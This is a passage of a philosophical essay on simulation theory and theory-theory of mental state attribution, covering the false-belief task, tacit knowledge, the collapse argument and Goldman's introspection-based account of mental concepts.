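# Does simulating another mind require mental concepts? Simulation theory and the attribution of beliefs and goals to machines

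## Simulation, mental concepts and the question between them

Simulation theory is a family of views in philosophy and psychology about how people work out what others think, want and will do. According to these views, people do this mainly by using their own mind as a model of the other person's. They imagine being in that person's place, find out what they would think or decide there, and expect the other person to think or decide the same. According to the main rival, theory-theory, people apply a body of knowledge, most of which they could not put into words, about how mental states cause one another and cause behaviour. Both are accounts of mental state attribution, the everyday skill of representing someone as having a belief, a desire, a feeling or another mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an example. Someone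 who thinks that Steve wants a banana and that he believes the shop still has some can explain why he has just left home, predict where he is heading and meet him there.

### Two routes to the chocolate

The standard test case in this debate is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. A child watches a puppet show in which Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to the cupboard. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes the best-known variant, in which a puppet called Sally leaves the room and another called Anne moves her toy. Most children answer correctly from about the age of four, while many younger children point to where the object is now.

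The task works only because the mother moves the chocolate. If she had left it alone, a child could answer correctly by pointing to it, without thinking about Maxi's mind. Robert Gordon, one of the founders of simulation theory, calls this strategy "total projection", which means treating another person as if their view of the world were the same as one's own. In *The Mental Simulation Debate*, Davies (1994) reports the psychologist Paul Harris's point that researchers turned to false beliefs specifically to rule out total projection. They wanted evidence of a "theory of mind", and a task that total projection can solve provides none. Passing the false-belief task does require something more than total projection, but the two camps dispute whether that is a theory.

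On the theory-theorist's account, the child reasons from general principles. One must be roughly that a person who puts a thing somewhere, and does not see anyone move it, goes on believing that it is there. Another is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the law of the practical syllogism: if someone desires an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide on that action. The child saw that Maxi left the chocolate in the box and missed the move, and so infers that he believes it is still in the box. Maxi wants the chocolate and believes that going to the box will get it for him, so the child predicts that he will go there.

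According to theory-theorists, even a four-year-old knows these principles tacitly, meaning that they guide her judgements although she cannot state them. Davies compares this to grammar. Adults can tell whether a sentence of their own language is grammatical, though hardly any of them could write down the rules, and a dominant approach in cognitive science explains this ability by tacit knowledge. Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge of psychology comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think that children build and revise a theory much as scientists do, while Alan Leslie thinks that a specialised part of the mind matures and supplies the knowledge.

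A simulator reaches the same prediction differently. She pretends that the chocolate is still in the box and that she wants it, and asks herself where to go. She decides to go to the box, and expects Maxi to go there too. She uses no principle about what beliefs and desires lead to. She relies on her own readiness to act on such premises, whereas the theorist relied on the law of the practical syllogism.

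Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, two critics of simulation theory, compare the two routes with two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or she can build a model of the plane and see what happens to it. Someone simulating another mind does not have to build a model, because she can use her own mind as one. Stich and Nichols write in *Folk Psychology* (1992) that if the simulationists are right, the dominant explanatory strategy in cognitive science, which appeals to knowledge represented inside the head, fails in at least one crucial area.

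### Running one's own decisions off-line

Gordon introduced simulation in 1986 with a case that concerns only oneself. He imagines that the world is as it actually is, except that he hears footsteps from the basement. He asks himself "what shall I do now?" and answers by declaring an intention. The footsteps and the intention are pretended, but much of what shapes the intention is real. Such a sound really would be unlikely without an intruder, and an intruder really would be awful. Gordon therefore changes only one premise and keeps the rest of his knowledge, his fears and his way of deciding.

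Predicting another person works the same way, except that the simulator makes what Gordon calls "adjustments for relevant differences". If a neighbour's teenage son sleeps in the basement, footsteps there will not alarm her, so whoever simulates her must also pretend to have a son sleeping there. When the difference lies in the person herself, the simulator must, as Davies explains Gordon's view, simulate being her, with her traits, and not just being in her situation.

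This is usually called off-line simulation, which means running one's own reasoning or decision-making on pretended inputs without acting on the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with ordinary, on-line deciding. For example, Frank stands in front of a café, wants a beer and believes that he can buy one inside. His decision-making takes this desire and belief as inputs and produces a decision, and he walks in. Someone at home who imagines being Frank puts pretended versions of the same desire and belief into her own decision-making and gets a pretended decision to walk in, but doesn't act on it. Alvin Goldman, who joined Gordon's side in 1989, makes this off-line system an integral part of his theory, while Gordon regards it as a plausible extra hypothesis and prefers to talk of identifying with the other person in imagination.

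Why should anyone trust the result? Daniel Dennett raised a famous doubt in 1987. If he makes believe that he is a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on how much physics he knows. Why should it be any different when he makes believe that he has your beliefs? In that case simulation would be theory under another name. Goldman answers that a simulation can be accurate without any theory, provided that two conditions hold:

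- the process that drives the simulation is the same as the process that drives the target, or relevantly similar to it;
- the simulator starts from the same states as the target, or from relevantly similar ones.

If simulator and target start in matching states and go through the same process, they end in matching states, just as two calculators of the same make show the same sum when given the same numbers. Goldman calls such a simulation process-driven. Two people usually share the relevant processes, but a person and a bridge do not, so pretending to be a bridge has to be theory-driven.

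These conditions apply to the two people, not to what the simulator knows. Frank Jackson objected in 1999 that the simulator must at least assume that others resemble her psychologically, which is already a small piece of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that simulation can depend on this resemblance without the simulator assuming it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure without knowing any chemistry. That seems right about running a simulation, but it leaves open whether someone who relies on the result should have a reason to think the other person is similar.

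Simulation can go wrong when any of these conditions isn't met. A child who leaves the chocolate in the cupboard when she simulates Maxi has started from the wrong state. The process can also fail to match. Jane Heal, who proposed a simulation theory independently of Gordon in the same year, points out that nobody can learn how a drug will affect a friend's mood by imagining having taken it. The drug does not work by giving the friend reasons, so thinking through reasons will not reproduce its effect, and predicting that effect requires information about the drug.

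Resemblance alone does not make one mental state a simulation of another. Suppose that Lisa is looking at a banana, and a prodigy with a vast knowledge of vision calculates her way to a mental image like Lisa's experience. The prodigy has produced the image by theory, not simulation. Susan Hurley concluded that simulation requires reuse: the simulator must put to a secondary use the same type of mechanism that, in its primary use, produces the target's state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts a definition that requires both resemblance and reuse. By this definition, when Napoleon pictured a red apple in 1815, his image was a simulation of every sight of a red apple that anyone has had since. The encyclopedia accepts this odd result because it is defining a technical term, not describing what Napoleon was trying to do.

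Their answer is reasonable, but it shows that simulation alone is not enough to attribute anything to anyone. Something has to connect the child's make-believe to Maxi as *his* belief, and the obvious candidate is the concept of belief.

### What it takes to have the concept of belief

A mental concept is a concept of a kind of mental state, such as belief. Having beliefs does not require having the concept of belief. Maxi can be wrong about where the chocolate is without ever thinking about beliefs, and Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, allows that a thinker could be incapable of thoughts about other people's thoughts. A child who tells the experimenter what Maxi believes is doing something more demanding than having a belief.

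P. F. Strawson argued in *Individuals* (1959) that a person can ascribe experiences to herself only if she is also prepared to ascribe them to others, and that the words keep exactly the same sense when she does. His example was "is in pain", and Davies applies the point to "believes that penguins waddle". The requirement is hard to meet because the grounds in the two cases are so different. Anna attributes to Maxi the belief that the chocolate is in the box because she saw what he did and what he missed, but she does not watch her own behaviour to find out what she believes about penguins. This raises the question of why "believes" expresses one concept and not two that share a word. Davies adopts a strict test from Christopher Peacocke, on which a good account must rule out that "I believe that penguins waddle" is true when Anna says it while "She believes that penguins waddle", said of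 Anna, is false.

Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that whenever someone is in a position to assert that penguins waddle, she is also in a position to assert "I believe that penguins waddle" (Gordon later made this procedure, the ascent routine, central to his own view). But Evans denied that mastering the procedure is enough to understand what one is saying. A speaker could put "I believe that" in front of every assertion and mean nothing by it. To understand the words, she must think of believing that penguins waddle as something that can be true of subjects other than herself.

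To master a mental concept, a person must understand it well enough to apply it in the same sense to herself and to others. She must also accept that a belief can be false, which is hardest with her own present beliefs because to her they look just like the facts.

A year after Strawson's book, W. V. Quine suggested that reporting another person's belief is a kind of dramatic performance. The reporter projects herself into the speaker's state of mind and says what comes naturally to her in that state. For Davies, the central philosophical problem is whether an account like Quine's can meet Strawson's requirement. He worked through several attempts and left the answer open.

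### Four questions in one

The question whether simulating another mind requires mental concepts is really four questions, and writers on both sides often run them together:

- Does a person need mental concepts in order to run a simulation?
- Does she need them to choose its inputs?
- Does she need them to read off the output and ascribe it to someone?
- Does simulating help to constitute mastery of mental concepts, so that it is part of what having them consists in?

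Whether running a simulation requires mental concepts depends largely on what the simulator imagines. She might imagine "I believe that the chocolate is in the box" and "I want the chocolate", and arrive at "I intend to go to the box". All these thoughts involve mental concepts. Or she might just make believe that the chocolate is in the box and reason from there, in which case her thoughts are about chocolate and boxes, and she needs no mental concepts to run the simulation. Davies recommends that simulationists adopt the second version, since a mind that moves from "I believe" and "I want" to "I intend" is hard to tell apart from one that applies a tacit psychological theory. Gordon's basement case already fits the second version, since his premise is that there are footsteps, not that he believes there are.

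The inputs to a simulation are more troublesome. Heal argues that a simulator who still distinguishes herself from others must begin with a thought of the form "So-and-so believes that p", so her make-believe is only part of a larger thought about someone else's thought. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, describes simulation without this starting thought. His example is a woman who hides her treasure and does not know that it has since moved. An observer who wants to predict what she will do starts by planning from all the facts, as if for herself. Then, without thinking about the woman's beliefs, the observer disconnects the fact that the treasure has moved and adds the "as if" fact that it is still in the old place.

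But the observer presumably disconnects that fact and keeps the others because the woman did not *see* the move, and the concept of seeing is a mental concept. A simulationist of Gordon's kind can reply that a child might respond to something cruder, such as the owner's absence from the room, without thinking of it as bearing on her mind. That is possible, though the explanation then depends heavily on the cue. Goldman, by contrast, had granted by 2006 that theory may help to select the inputs, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

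How much a simulator needs mental concepts also depends on what she wants to know. A child could answer "Where will Maxi look?" by reporting where she would go in the pretence, but "Where does Maxi think the chocolate is?" is a question about a belief. A common argument, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that representing someone as being in a mental state just is judging that he is in it, and that nobody can make this judgement without the concept of the state. If Lisa sees the disgust on John's face and feels some disgust herself, her feeling is different from the judgement that John is disgusted. Goldman agrees, and on his account the simulator classifies her simulated state and then judges that the other person is in a state of that kind. Gordon disagrees, holding that simulating John in John's situation can already represent John's state of mind.

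The question about mastery concerns what having the concept of belief consists in, not what happens in a child's head during a puppet show. Heal holds that the capacity to think about someone's thought that p is an extension of the capacity to think about p. On her view, to see where Maxi's beliefs will lead him, we have to entertain them ourselves and think through what follows. She also accepts that people who do this grasp general notions such as belief and desire, and know in outline how the two combine to produce action. So one can hold both that simulation is part of mastery and that simulators use mental concepts.

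Davies supplies the reason why the answers can come apart. He separates four strands in each theory, two of them psychological and two philosophical.

| Strand | Theory-theory | Simulation theory |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological: how adults predict and explain one another | They apply a tacit theory | They use their own minds as models |
| Psychological: how children become able to do so | Their theory changes or matures | Their imagination becomes more flexible |
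| Philosophical: what mental states are | States with the causal roles that the theory specifies | Gordon offers a new reading of talk about beliefs; Goldman expects no answer from simulation |
| Philosophical: what mastery of mental concepts consists in | Tacit knowledge of the theory | Simulationists disagree |

Running a simulation, choosing its inputs and reading off its output belong to the psychological strands, while the question of whether simulating is part of mastering mental concepts belongs to the last philosophical strand. A person can be a simulationist about some strands and not others. Davies describes someone who thinks that simulation is a handy and mostly reliable way of producing guesses about what others will do, but that mastery of the concepts in those guesses is tacit knowledge of a theory, which she also uses to check the guesses. He also mentions the converse mixture,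 in which a child might begin by simulating, and some overseeing system in her mind might extract general principles from the results, so that she grows up to be a theorist. Experiments therefore bear on the strands unequally, since the philosophical claims, as Davies remarks, do not obviously predict anything about the attributions people will make.

The answers constrain one another in one place. If a child needs the concept of belief before she can simulate anyone else, she cannot have acquired it by simulating others. Gordon wants simulation to help explain the concept, so he has to show that she can choose the inputs to a simulation and represent another's state of mind without it. Goldman can let her use the concept for both tasks, as long as he can explain how she acquired it some other way.

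Theory-theorists such as Gopnik, Wellman and Leslie take mastery of mental concepts to be tacit knowledge of a theory. Goldman traces mental concepts to introspection, a quasi-perceptual process that detects and classifies one's own mental states. According to Gordon's radical simulationism, people represent other minds without introspection or mental concepts. Heal holds that simulating is part of having mental concepts.

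## The view that mastery is knowledge of a theory

According to theory-theorists about mastery, to have the concept of belief is to know tacitly how beliefs arise and what they lead to. Peter Carruthers (1996), in *Simulation and Self-knowledge*, holds that we understand belief, desire, perception and intention largely through the roles these notions play in folk psychology, the everyday theory of mind that people share. Similarly, someone who knows how bishops move and capture in chess knows all there is to know about what a bishop is.

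David Lewis worked out in 1972 how a theory can define its own terms without circularity. Sarah Robins summarises the method in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*. We first join everything people take for granted about mental states into one long statement, T(belief, desire, ...). We then replace each mental term with a variable and claim only that something fills each place: ∃x ∃y ... T(x, y, ...). A toy version might be: "There are states x and y such that facing a thing in good light tends to put people in x about it, and people who are in y towards a thing, and in x about how to get it, tend to go and get it." Belief is whatever fills the place of x, and the definition contains no mental words.

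This account easily meets Strawson's requirement. Its principles apply to everyone, so "believes" has the same sense whether Anna applies it to Maxi or to herself. Davies remarks that for the theory-theorist the first-person case is just one among others. The account also explains how a belief can be false. Someone who knows that beliefs come from what a person has seen and heard can work out that they will become false when the world changes without that person noticing.

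### One prediction, step by step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the law of the practical syllogism with someone who wants *The New York Times* and believes a shop called News & Booze sells it. Suppose this person, Paul, is walking past the shop and a friend wants to predict what he will do. She knows he wants the paper but has to work out what he believes.

1. If someone is in front of an object and looking at it, his eyes work and the conditions are good, then, other things being equal, he sees it. Paul is looking at a rack of newspapers in the window, so he sees that the shop has the *Times*.
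2. People generally believe what they see. So Paul believes that he can get the paper by going in.
3. Paul wants the paper and believes that going in will get it for him. By the law of the practical syllogism he will, other things being equal, decide to go in.

Belief is an effect in step 2 and a cause in step 3. If Paul had been looking at his phone, step 1 would fail, and so would the prediction.

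The phrase "other things being equal" covers many unstated conditions. If Paul had no money with him or were late for a train, his friend would withdraw the prediction without consulting a list of exceptions. Heal objects that theorists of inference and decision have struggled to explain how a thinker takes account of the relevant background facts, yet if theory-theorists are right, everyone tacitly mastered a solution in early childhood. She also complains that theory-theorists' examples are always trivial and schematic, as the example of Paul and his newspaper is.

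### What it is to know a theory tacitly

Goldman objected that philosophers' attempts to state the laws of folk psychology have been weak, which is odd if everybody uses those laws all the time. Stich and Nichols reply in *Folk Psychology* that three decades of work had not produced a good grammar of a single language either, and nobody concludes that speakers don't know their grammar. Davies accepts this reply but thinks theory-theorists must then explain how a person who tacitly knows a theory differs from one who merely behaves as if she did.

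Davies and Heal both use an account that Evans introduced and Davies developed. Davies illustrates it with reading aloud. One reader pronounces "dancer", "delusional" and "doctrinarian" correctly because she has a rule for the letter d, while another has memorised each word separately. They may pronounce all the words alike. But if a single state inside the first reader underlies her pronunciation of every d-word, damage to that state will impair them all, whereas the second reader could lose "dancer" and keep "delusional".

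In general, a person tacitly knows a theory if each of its principles has a matching component inside her. That component must cause her to move from premises to conclusions in the same steps that the principle justifies logically. The overall causal structure must also match the theory's logical structure. Robins points out that experimenters can test for such a match. Psychologists ask people to read out invented words such as "gebful" and "gebic", which nobody can have memorised, and infer from the pronunciations which rules the readers have.

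The account implies that a child should get related belief attributions right or wrong together. If she tacitly knows that people believe what they see, one component handles every such case, and until she has it she should get them all wrong.

The comparison with grammar also raises a difficulty for the claim about mastery. English speakers tacitly know the rules for subordinate clauses, but most have no concept of a subordinate clause. Davies says that people who tacitly know a theory mostly lack the concepts needed to state it, so it is unclear why tacit knowledge of psychology should amount to having the concept of belief. I think the best answer for the theory-theorist is that only the principles are tacit. A child thinks explicitly that Maxi left his chocolate in the box, and concludes explicitly that he believes it is still there. She applies the concept of belief herself, whereas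 a speaker who judges that a sentence sounds wrong applies no grammatical concept. The child's tacit knowledge explains why she applies the concept where she does.

### Learning the theory or growing into it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the learning that Gopnik and Wellman compare to a scientist's depends on a general-purpose Bayesian mechanism, which adjusts confidence in a hypothesis according to how well it fits the evidence. Davies reports that Gopnik and Wellman place the decisive change from one mentalistic theory to another between the ages of about two and a half and four. Before this change, a child has simple notions of wanting and seeing but lacks the notion of a belief as a representation of the world that may be wrong. She can say what Maxi wants and sees, and predict a good deal from that.

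Stich and Nichols add that a child may acquire the theory one piece at a time. She might already know how beliefs and desires lead to action while knowing little about where beliefs come from. She would then credit everyone with her own beliefs, and would predict that Maxi will look in the cupboard. In experiments by Wimmer and his colleagues, many three-year-olds denied that another child knew what was in a box, even though that child had just looked inside. Stich and Nichols suggest that these children know that people who say something usually know it, but haven't yet learned that looking also gives knowledge.

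Carruthers, like Leslie, thinks that much of the theory is innate and matures rather than being learned. Leslie gives a central role to metarepresentation, the mental representation of another representational state, as in the thought that Mummy is pretending the banana is a telephone. Children usually understand and join in such games by two and a half, well before they can answer questions about Maxi. On Leslie's account, a child can therefore think about someone's attitude to a made-up situation while she still fails with false beliefs. If the theory is innate, a child may also have the concept of belief before she can use it reliably to answer an adult's questions.

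Goldman's objection about acquisition is stronger against the learned version. Nobody teaches children the laws of psychology, and if each child worked them out alone, it would be strange that they all reached the same theory, since scientists so often reach different ones. Stich and Nichols answer that natural selection probably gave children either innate knowledge or a special-purpose way of learning. Leslie and Carruthers can accept that answer, but it fits poorly with the view that children learn the theory in a general-purpose way. Gopnik and Wellman would do better to say that children agree because their evidence is so similar, since people everywhere look at things, reach for them and make mistakes about them.

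### The argument that simulation collapses into theory

Some philosophers have argued that simulation is itself the use of a tacit theory. If they are right, simulation theory is a form of theory-theory, and evidence that people simulate does not show that they do so without a theory.

The argument began with Dennett's example of a suspension bridge. If someone wrongly thinks that no bridge can carry more than its own weight, she will imagine collapsing when she pretends to be a two-ton bridge with a three-ton elephant walking across it, because her pretence follows her theory. Goldman replied that people who simulate one another need no such theory because they share the relevant processes. Robins thinks this reply is less decisive than it seems. We learn about bridges by instruction and come to understand minds without effort, but knowledge acquired in different ways may still be of the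 same kind. So a decision-making mechanism might itself embody tacit knowledge of psychology.

Davies shows how a simulator could tacitly know a psychological theory. In the version of simulation he advises against, she moves from "I believe" and "I want" to "I intend", and a psychological theory would license exactly these steps. When two of the theory's predictions rely on the same law, her simulations of them may rely on the same component of her mind. If so, she tacitly knows the theory by the test of matching structure.

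His remedy, leaving out "I believe", works because the process that takes her from one thought to the next then connects only thoughts about chocolate and boxes. None of these thoughts is about a mental state, so the process cannot embody principles of psychology. Stich and Nichols object that nobody can pretend to believe that the cookies are in the jar without understanding what it is to believe it. The remedy answers this objection too, because a person can imagine that the cookies are in the jar without that understanding.

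Davies and Tony Stone defended the remedy in 2001 with a case that Robins reports. Vincent knows that Yvonne believes "A or B" and also believes "not B". He takes up these thoughts himself, concludes A, and predicts that Yvonne believes A. He could reason the same way about his keys. If they are in the kitchen or the car, and they aren't in the car, they are in the kitchen. He may be using a tacit principle, but it is a principle of logic, and knowing it is quite different from knowing that people follow it when they reason.

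Robins objects that everyday predictions also involve desires. Yvonne wants to visit the zoo and believes that she will go if it is sunny. Vincent's prediction should depend on whether she believes that it is sunny or only wishes it were. He must therefore keep track of which input is a belief and which is a desire, and Robins concludes that his simulation has to represent mental states. But Vincent keeps his own beliefs and desires apart without labelling them. He goes out if he believes that it is sunny but not if he only wishes it were, even if he never thinks "I believe". Pretend beliefs and pretend desires could likewise differ in their effects.

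Heal's objection is harder to answer. She imagines that she could unhook her heart, feed it pretend inputs and observe the result, all without being aware of it. When she learns that a man has climbed three flights of stairs and wonders what his heart will do, it simply occurs to her that it will speed up to 120 beats a minute. Her heart's size, layout and muscle each contribute to such answers. If illness changed one of these features, a whole group of her answers would change together, just as if she had altered one axiom of a theory of hearts. By the test of matching structure, she tacitly knows a theory of hearts because she has a heart she can consult. By the same test, anyone who can run her own mind off-line tacitly knows a theory of minds.

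Heal argues that Davies's remedy does not help against this, because nothing in the example depends on what the simulator imagines. A simulator begins with the explicit thought that someone believes that p and ends with an explicit prediction about that person. The pattern linking such thoughts to such predictions justifies crediting the simulator with tacit knowledge, whatever happens in between.

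Simulationists have several ways to resist:

- Christopher Peacocke, and later Davies and Stone, restrict tacit knowledge to systems that represent things. Heart muscle represents nothing, so this disposes of the heart. It does not by itself dispose of minds.
- Goldman, like Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, thinks that an account of tacit knowledge with this result must be wrong. Robins replies that they offer no better account, and that experimenters rely on this one.
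- Heal points out that the argument assumes that there is a theory, simple enough for people to know, that yields detailed predictions about what someone will think. If there is none, a simulator has nothing of the kind to know tacitly.

Bill Wringe accepts the collapse but argues that simulation, if true, is the deeper explanation, because people who simulate must have a theory in this thin sense, whereas people who have such a theory need not simulate. Robins replies that any detailed version of theory-theory is deeper in the same way than the bare claim that people have some theory or other.

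A theory-theorist about mastery should be wary of Heal's example. The woman with the unhooked heart can predict heart rates, but she need not understand what a valve is or why muscle matters. If she still counts as having tacit knowledge of a theory, such knowledge cannot be enough for mastering the theory's concepts. The collapse argument may succeed as a claim about how people make predictions, but only by weakening "tacit knowledge" so far that it no longer explains what having the concept of belief consists in.

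### Must the simulator assume that others are like her?

Jackson raised a different objection, that even if the simulation itself contains no psychology, the simulator has to apply its result to another person. Davies and Stone call the assumption the simulator seems to need the Me-You Principle: if my mental life would be thus-and-so in certain circumstances, then, other things being equal, so is the mental life of another person who is in them. Robins says that Goldman, Heal, Currie and Ravenscroft all allow simulation some theoretical background of this sort.

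The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the simulator to salt, which dissolves without knowing any chemistry. This is a good reply to the objection that the simulator must hold an explicit belief about similarity, but it is less effective against the objection that she has tacit knowledge. Salt has no thoughts, whereas the simulator regularly moves from "I would go to the box" to "he will go to the box". If a single component in her makes all such moves, then by the test of matching structure, she has tacit knowledge of the Me-You Principle.

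The simulationist can grant this without conceding much about mastery, because the principle doesn't cover where beliefs come from or what they do. Someone could know it tacitly and have no idea how a belief differs from a wish. On the theory-theorist's own account, she would then lack the concept of belief.

### Where the mind keeps the information

Jerry Fodor pointed out to Stich and Nichols that people may make their own decisions by applying a tacit theory of decision. If so, a simulator who runs her decision-making off-line uses a tacit theory too. Stich and Nichols count such a case in favor of simulation theory, the view they oppose. They consider their own view correct only if people predict others using information stored outside the mind's system for practical reasoning. This information need not take the form of sentences or rules.

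Davies notes that a theory-theorist might have to accept the odd result that people carry two copies of the same theory, one for making decisions and one for understanding others. Heal develops the point by imagining someone who predicts others by experimenting on a spare mind inside her head. This person would count as having a theory, while someone who used her only mind for the same purpose would count as simulating. Heal doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind could depend on this difference.

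She seems to be right about concept mastery. Imagine two people who attribute the same beliefs on the same grounds and equally allow that their own beliefs may be false. One uses a separate store of information and the other uses her own practical reasoning. It would be strange to say that only one of them has the concept of belief. The subject of the information could matter, though. "If you want the paper and the shop sells it, go to the shop" is advice about shops and newspapers, while "people who want the paper and believe that the shop sells it tend to go there" is about people's minds. A system for practical reasoning might contain the advice and no generalisation about minds. Stich and Nichols ask a good question about mental architecture, and experiments can provide evidence about it, but the answer would not tell us what the concept of belief consists in.

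### Carruthers on knowing one's own mind

Carruthers defends theory-theory as an account of self-knowledge, where it looks weakest. Anna knows what she believes about penguins without watching herself or applying any law she is aware of. Davies reports Harris's observation that even very young children are accurate about what they are currently thinking, pretending, seeing or wanting. If children applied the same theory to themselves as to others, we would expect them to find knowing their own minds about as hard as knowing other people's.

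In his 1996 chapter, Carruthers accepts that simulation may explain how we attribute beliefs and desires to others, and perhaps in some cases to ourselves, but he denies that it can provide the basis of our conception of a being with a mind, or of our knowledge of one. A simulator who attributes the result of her pretence to Maxi must already be able to recognise a belief as a belief, so simulationists need to explain how she recognises her own beliefs as beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Carruthers argues that no version of simulation theory explains this adequately.

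Carruthers developed the objection in later work. In 2009 he argued against Goldman, who holds that we understand others by first detecting our own states. If Goldman were right, there should be creatures that can detect their own mental states but cannot attribute any to others, and some people should have lost the second ability but kept the first. Carruthers finds neither. In 2011 he argued that Gordon's ascent routine is too narrow. Anna can find out whether she believes that penguins waddle by asking herself whether they do, but she cannot use this method to find out whether she intends to visit them, or whether she fears or merely supposes that they are dying out.

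The point about scope is strong, since the concept of belief is of little use without the concepts of wanting and intending. The missing cases are weaker evidence, because it is hard to see how anyone would recognise a creature that knew its own mind and nobody else's, and because two abilities can break down together when they share a part, even if one depends on the other. Gaps in the rival accounts also don't show that a theory fills them. Carruthers still has to explain how Anna can apply a theory to herself so quickly, and with so little evidence about her own behaviour, that she seems simply to notice what she believes.

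## Goldman's view that mental concepts come from introspection

Alvin Goldman holds that Anna seems to notice what she believes because she does notice it, by introspection, which is a simpler explanation than Carruthers's. He thinks her concepts of belief and desire also come from introspection, and that she then uses them to attribute beliefs and desires to other people.

### Why a simulator needs mental concepts twice

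The philosopher John Michael, in *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, divides theory-theory into mental concepts and the generalisations that connect them. Goldman gives up only the generalisations, since a simulator can use her own mind instead.

She still needs mental concepts at two points. To choose her pretended inputs, she has to attribute some beliefs and desires to the other person. After running the simulation, she has to identify the state it has put her in, because a pretended decision to leave and a pretended fear of leaving support different predictions.

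Unlike theory-theorists, Goldman doesn't have the generalisations he would need to define belief by its causal role, as Lewis did, so he needs a different account of the concept of belief. According to *What is Folk Psychology and Who Cares?* (Michael, 2009), Goldman holds that mental concepts have an introspective component that no description of a state's causal role can capture.

The need for concepts at the start also threatens a regress. If Anna must know some of Tom's beliefs before she can simulate him, she must have learned them earlier, perhaps because he told her or because she had already simulated him. The regress can end in something simpler, such as Tom's looking at the same scene as Anna. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people who look at the same scene will very probably have the same visual experience, so Anna can use hers as a guide to Tom's.

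### Tom, Fido and the three stages

Suppose Anna knows that Tom believes both that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. She concludes that Tom also believes that Fido enjoys watching television. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this example to explain Goldman's 2006 account, which it calls the three-stage model.

1. Simulation. Anna imagines believing what Tom believes and feeds these imagined beliefs into her own reasoning, which she runs off-line. The result is an imagined belief that Fido enjoys watching television.
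2. Introspection. Anna's introspective mechanism detects this imagined belief and classifies it as a belief.
3. Judgement. Anna judges that Tom believes that Fido enjoys watching television.

Each stage causes the next, but only the judgement attributes anything to Tom. At the end of stage 1, Anna has a thought about Fido but none about Tom's mind, because she has relied on logic rather than psychology, as Vincent did with Yvonne's beliefs.

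After classifying the state as a belief, Anna still needs to specify what the belief is about. Goldman proposes that she copies the content of the imagined belief, in this case that Fido enjoys watching television, into her judgement about Tom. Introspection therefore only has to supply the type of state, such as belief, hope or desire.

With emotions, stage 1 may not require deliberate imagining. In a 2003 brain-imaging study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bruno Wicker and colleagues showed people videos of disgusted faces and later had them inhale foul smells. The left anterior insula responded preferentially in both conditions. On Goldman's account, Lisa catches John's disgust in this way before she classifies it and attributes it to him.

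Two activities can share a brain region without one helping to cause the other. Better evidence comes from people with Huntington's disease, who have difficulty feeling disgust. Luca Barlassina argued in 2013 that, as simulation theory predicts, they are also bad at recognising it in faces, although their perception and their knowledge about disgust are intact. They can still attribute disgust correctly from other visual cues, so they evidently still have the concept. This is compatible with Goldman's view, because Huntington's disease usually begins in adulthood, and the patients would have had many years to learn the concept from their own disgust. The finding therefore supports Goldman's claim about how people read faces but does not test his claim about where the concept comes from.

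### From feelings to neural properties

Goldman changed his mind about how introspection works. In 1989 he held that we grasp mental concepts mainly through the first-person case, but that view didn't explain how a person recognises her own states. In 1993 he proposed that she recognises them by how they feel.

The proposal is plausible for sensations. Someone who wakes up with a headache knows that it is a headache before she has any idea what caused it or what it will make her do, so it would be odd to say that she identified it by its causal role. But Goldman also applied the idea to beliefs and desires, and it is much less obvious that believing penguins waddle feels like anything in particular. Nichols and Stich object in *Reading One's Own Mind* that the account is under-described and can be read in two importantly different ways.

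By 2006 Goldman no longer relied on feelings to explain introspection. He described it as transduction, the conversion of one kind of signal into another, as when a microphone turns sound into an electric current. The input consists of the neural properties of a particular mental state, and the output is a category such as "belief". Anna does not need to know anything about neurons to classify her mental state this way, just as she does not need to know about wavelengths to see that a tomato is red.

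Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Introspection, What?*, groups this account with others on which the mind monitors itself through one simple detection mechanism or a few closely related ones. Nichols and Stich, who also hold an account of this kind, put beliefs in one "box" and desires in another, but these boxes are only a way of describing what the states do. A mechanism can't detect which box a state is in, but it can respond to the neural properties in Goldman's account because they are physical.

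The change also removes the need for every belief to have a characteristic feel. But it commits Goldman to the empirical claim that beliefs about penguins, trains and arithmetic share a neural property that desires lack, and nobody has yet found such a property.

### Telling hope from despair

If each type of mental state had its own internal marker, the mind would need a very large number of markers. Goldman therefore tentatively suggested that introspection is sensitive to only a few parameters, and that each type of state is a different combination of values of these parameters. The three he named are how convinced one is, how good or bad the prospect seems (its valence), and how one's body feels.

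Michael uses a baseball example to show what the parameters are for. Sammy says "The Yankees will win", and Gertrude understands that he is in despair about it. She can now predict how he will react if someone offers him champagne, if he hears that the Yankees have unexpectedly lost, or if he meets a person in a Yankees shirt. She would have expected different reactions if he had been hoping for a Yankees victory or coolly predicting one. Sammy thinks the same thing will happen in each case, so Gertrude cannot tell the cases apart by considering the Yankees' chances and has to identify his attitude.

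| Parameter | Hope | Despair |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Fairly uncertain | Nearly certain |
| Valence | Fairly positive | Negative |
| Bodily feeling | Perhaps a faster heartbeat and an upright posture | Bodily changes typical of despair |

The scheme works well for this pair but less well for others. Suppose Anna intends to go to a party on Saturday, while her sister expects to end up there because their parents always insist. Both are nearly certain they will go, both like the prospect, and there is no reason their bodies should feel different, so the scheme has trouble distinguishing Anna's intention from her sister's prediction. Goldman could add a parameter for being committed to doing something, but each addition weakens the claim that a few parameters are enough.

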